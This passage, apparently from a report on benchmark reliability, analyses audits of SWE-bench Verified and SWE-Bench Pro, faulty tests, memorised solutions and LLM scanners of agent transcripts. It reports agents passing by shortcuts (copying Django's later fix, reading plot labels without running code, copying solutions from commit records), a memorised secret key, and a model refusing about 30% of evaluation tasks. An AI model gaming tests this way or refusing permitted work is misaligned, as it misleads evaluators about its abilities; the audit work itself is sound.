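Taking the most severe of the three developers' ratings removes many sound tasks. If each developer independently flagged 10% of the sound tasks by mistake, this rule would remove 27% of them. But a flawed task could remain only if all three developers missed the flaw.

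### The audit of 138 tasks

Many flawed tasks remained even so. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, to have serious faults:

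- In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the code that a valid solution did not need. One suite for the tool pylint imports a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a solution that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not request. One issue for the mathematics library SymPy describes a single problem, but the developers had fixed three at once, and the tests cover all three.
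- The other seven tasks had various other faults.

According to the announcement's summary, all 82 were due to tests that reject correct solutions. In the fuller description, the faults were in the tests, the problem description or both, so the summary may slightly overstate the share caused by tests.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks and 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI checked. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks based on o3's failures, and test suites that reject valid solutions cause failures. If it did apply, only 203 tasks would be sound, yet the best published score at the time, 80.9%, means about 404 tasks were solved. The 16.4% rate would be correct for the whole benchmark only if the other 362 tasks had no faults. As with guard models, checking only failures cannot reveal undeserved successes.

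If the 500 tasks are typical of those that passed the original screening, at least 7% of all flawed tasks got past all three developers who reviewed them. If their errors were independent, each developer must have missed about 41% of the flawed tasks. More probably, the developers tended to overlook the same faults, or the engineers in 2026 applied a stricter standard.

Eight months earlier, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, gave a lower estimate. Brand and Denain reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved and found 14 invalid, which suggests that such tasks make up about 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raised the figure to 10%. OpenAI's audit covered more tasks and found faults in 59% of them, compared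 with 35% in Brand and Denain's review. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and Brand and Denain say that they deliberately judged tasks strictly to get an upper bound. The difference therefore probably depends on who reviewed the tasks and what they counted as a fault.

Faulty tests can also reward a model for remembering the developers' solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its chain of thought, the model mentioned that version 4.1 of the web framework Django had introduced a setting with that name. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions or descriptions from memory.

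Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6 points the best score had gained in the previous six months. This does not prove that memory caused the rise, since the 31 successes belong to one model and earlier models may also have remembered solutions. But the error is differential, because a model loses fewer points to faulty tests if it has seen the developers' fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another one, SWE-Bench Pro.

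Some tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent or the tests' requirements, for example because a test needs internet access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 such tasks from its evaluations and notes that OpenAI used only 477 tasks for GPT-5. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could have solved between 71.6% and 76.2% of all 500, so small differences between published scores may reflect which tasks the developers left out.

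### Wrong solutions that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite error, incorrect solutions that pass because the tests are too weak. Their system adds tests for parts of the code that the existing suite does not reach. It also generates plausible but wrong solutions and writes tests that reject them. It strengthened the test suites for 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing solutions from the 30 leading agents.

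The top agent fell from first place to fifth when its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The ranking changed because weak tests had helped some agents more than others. Some of the rejections may be mistakes, since automatically written tests can require unnecessary details. Brand and Denain warn that a task may become impossible if only the developers' own fix can pass the extra tests.

The top agent lost 83 tasks in this check, almost the same number as the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. If both audits are right, false positives and false negatives could largely cancel out in the agent's overall score. This is of little help in a risk assessment, because the balance depends on the agent. An agent that remembers the developers' fixes has fewer false negatives, so its score is more likely to be too high.

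### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways:

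- AI agents examined each task's code, ran its tests and studied failed attempts. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers assessed each task and formed a first opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. The audit covers more kinds of fault than the earlier one, including misleading instructions and tests that are too weak. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

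Agents can pass broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score, and OpenAI did not publish corrected scores that would show which.

The 30% also depends on the filter, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth. If 5% of those are broken too, the total rises by about 3 percentage points. But the engineers saw only tasks the filter flagged, so the audit does not measure how often they would call an ordinary task broken.

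*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit that avoids this gap. Its team ran an automated check on 34 randomly chosen agent tasks from the Harbor-Index collection, and people reviewed all 34, including those the check had passed. They confirmed 12 of its 14 flags and found three defects it had missed, such as a wrong reference answer. If those three were in separate unflagged tasks, the check found 12 of 15 defective tasks, a sensitivity of 80%. The audit also found tasks whose graders rejected the official solution. Running that solution through the grader is an easy way to find such faults, but it cannot detect tests that reject other valid solutions.

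Other audits of SWE-Bench Pro agree that its faults are common but give very different numbers:

- In May 2026, the company Datacurve reported that the benchmark's graders had given wrong verdicts on about a third of the runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, and its figure counts runs instead of tasks.
- *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected version whose makers collected 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty. They revised 102 of these, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. Public reports are unlikely to cover every fault, so this number is probably too low.
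- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a review of all 731 tasks, in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking problems that AI agents had flagged. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark.

The last figure includes tasks that the team repaired because an agent could pass them by cheating, so it is not an error rate comparable to OpenAI's 30%. The tests for such a task could still have judged an honest solution correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

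### Reading transcripts

Neither a test suite nor its score shows how an agent arrived at its solution. An auditor can find out from the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote, every command it ran and every result it received. Transcripts can be too long for people to read in full, since some evaluations use 100 million tokens or more per task. In July 2026, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested whether language models could do the first reading. They looked for four kinds of flaw:

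- The agent has access to the answer, the hidden tests or the official solution.
- A tool, website or software package fails for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's ability.
- The instructions leave out a requirement, such as the number of decimal places, so a correct answer may fail.
- The agent can succeed by guessing.

Reviewers rated each flaw from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether runs pass). A rating of 1 meant the case was ambiguous, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a violation.

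The first kind of flaw produces false positives. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research by running its code. One task required the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the labels in the plotting program without running any of the three. In SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched Django's history, found the developers' later fix and copied it, including the comments. Both agents passed without showing the ability the task was supposed to measure.

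Vague instructions produce false negatives. Another CORE-Bench task asks for the colour of a line and accepts "blue" but not "light blue". Tool failures and refusals can also cause false negatives. Mohl and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute review of 6,390 transcripts, in which one model had refused about 30% of the tasks. Anyone who looked only at the pass rate would have mistaken those refusals for a lack of ability, which is a serious error in an evaluation meant to show what a model could do if misused.

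Not every suspicious transcript reveals a flaw. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into one application with a secret key that it had apparently memorized in training. The reviewer rated this case as ambiguous because the key is public, so an attacker might also know it.

### How many flaws the scanners missed

The language models that read the transcripts, which Mohl and colleagues call scanners, were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their sensitivity varied greatly. GPT-5.4 found 93% of the violations that involved guessing, while Sonnet found 17% of those that involved tool failures. Only 16% of GPT-5.4's flags for tool failure were correct, partly because it treated the missing software in CORE-Bench as a fault, when installing that software is part of the task.

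These figures are corrected for how the team chose transcripts to check. For vague instructions, people checked 163 of 895 transcripts and deliberately included a large share of the flagged ones. They found 20 violations, of which GPT-5.4 had flagged 14. The published sensitivity is 25%, rather than the 70% these raw counts give, because the missed violations came mostly from groups in which people had checked only a small fraction of the transcripts. Each missed violation therefore represents many more among the transcripts nobody checked.

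The team therefore weighted every checked transcript by the size of its group divided by the number checked in that group. If people check 25 of 500 unflagged transcripts, each of the 25 counts as 20. A few missed violations can therefore change the estimate a lot, so its 95% interval runs from 13% to 51%.

Even the corrected sensitivities may be too high. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while they checked, which would have helped them notice flaws a scanner had found but not those it had missed. Reviewers also disagreed about borderline cases. Neither people nor scanners can find a flaw that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as a fault in the scoring program.

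A flaw may also exist without affecting a particular run. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave agents the official solution, the agents often ignored it and worked on the task honestly, and sometimes failed. A clean transcript is therefore evidence about one model's behaviour, and a model that looks for shortcuts might still exploit the task. The team suggests finding such flaws with agents that deliberately try to cheat.

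### How many clean transcripts are enough

If a reviewer finds no violations in a sample, the true rate may still be above zero. To calculate how high it could be, suppose that people check every flag, so that no false alarms remain, and that the transcripts are independent. The chance that the reviewer finds a violation in any one transcript is then the violation rate times the reviewer's sensitivity, and for n transcripts:

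probability of finding nothing = (1 − rate × sensitivity)ⁿ

To rule out a given rate with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rate × sensitivity)

If the violation rate is 5% and the reviewer catches half of the violations, the product is 2.5%. The formula gives −2.996 / −0.0253, or 118.3, so the reviewer needs 119 clean transcripts. Mohl and colleagues give the same figure. Dividing 3 by the product gives a quick approximation of 120.

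| Reviewer's sensitivity | To rule out a 5% rate | To rule out a 3% rate | To rule out a 2.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 119 | 199 | 239 |
| 80% | 74 | 124 | 149 |
| 100% | 59 | 99 | 119 |

The paper's figures for a rate of 2.5% do not match the formula. To rule out that rate, the paper gives 199 clean transcripts for a reviewer who catches half of the violations and 99 for one who catches all of them, but the formula gives 239 and 119. Ruling out 2.5% with 199 transcripts would require a sensitivity of 60%, and with 99 it would require an impossible 120%. The paper most likely names the wrong rate, because both of its figures are exactly right for 3%.

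The assumed sensitivity of 50% is too high for some of the scanners. GPT-5.4's sensitivity is 25% for vague instructions, so 119 clean transcripts rule out only rates above about 10%. Sonnet's is 17% for tool failures, which raises the limit to about 15%. Measuring sensitivity well takes far more work than the clean sample does. Mohl and colleagues recommend using about 100 confirmed violations, and if one transcript in ten contains a violation, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find them.

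The transcripts are also seldom independent, because runs of the same task share its instructions, tools and tests, much as MLCommons's calibration answers shared seeds. To estimate how many tasks are flawed, an auditor should therefore draw tasks at random first and treat repeated runs of one task as a group.

The runs that most affect a time horizon estimate are those on the longest tasks, and there are too few of them to check by sampling. In the example with ten 16-hour tasks, finding no cheating in any of the ten runs would rule out only cheating rates above 26% if the reviewer catches every cheat, and only rates above 52% if the reviewer catches half. Yet three undetected cheats would raise the estimated horizon from 10 hours to 91. Evaluators should therefore read the transcript of every successful run on the longest tasks before they fit the curve, preferably with more than one reviewer.
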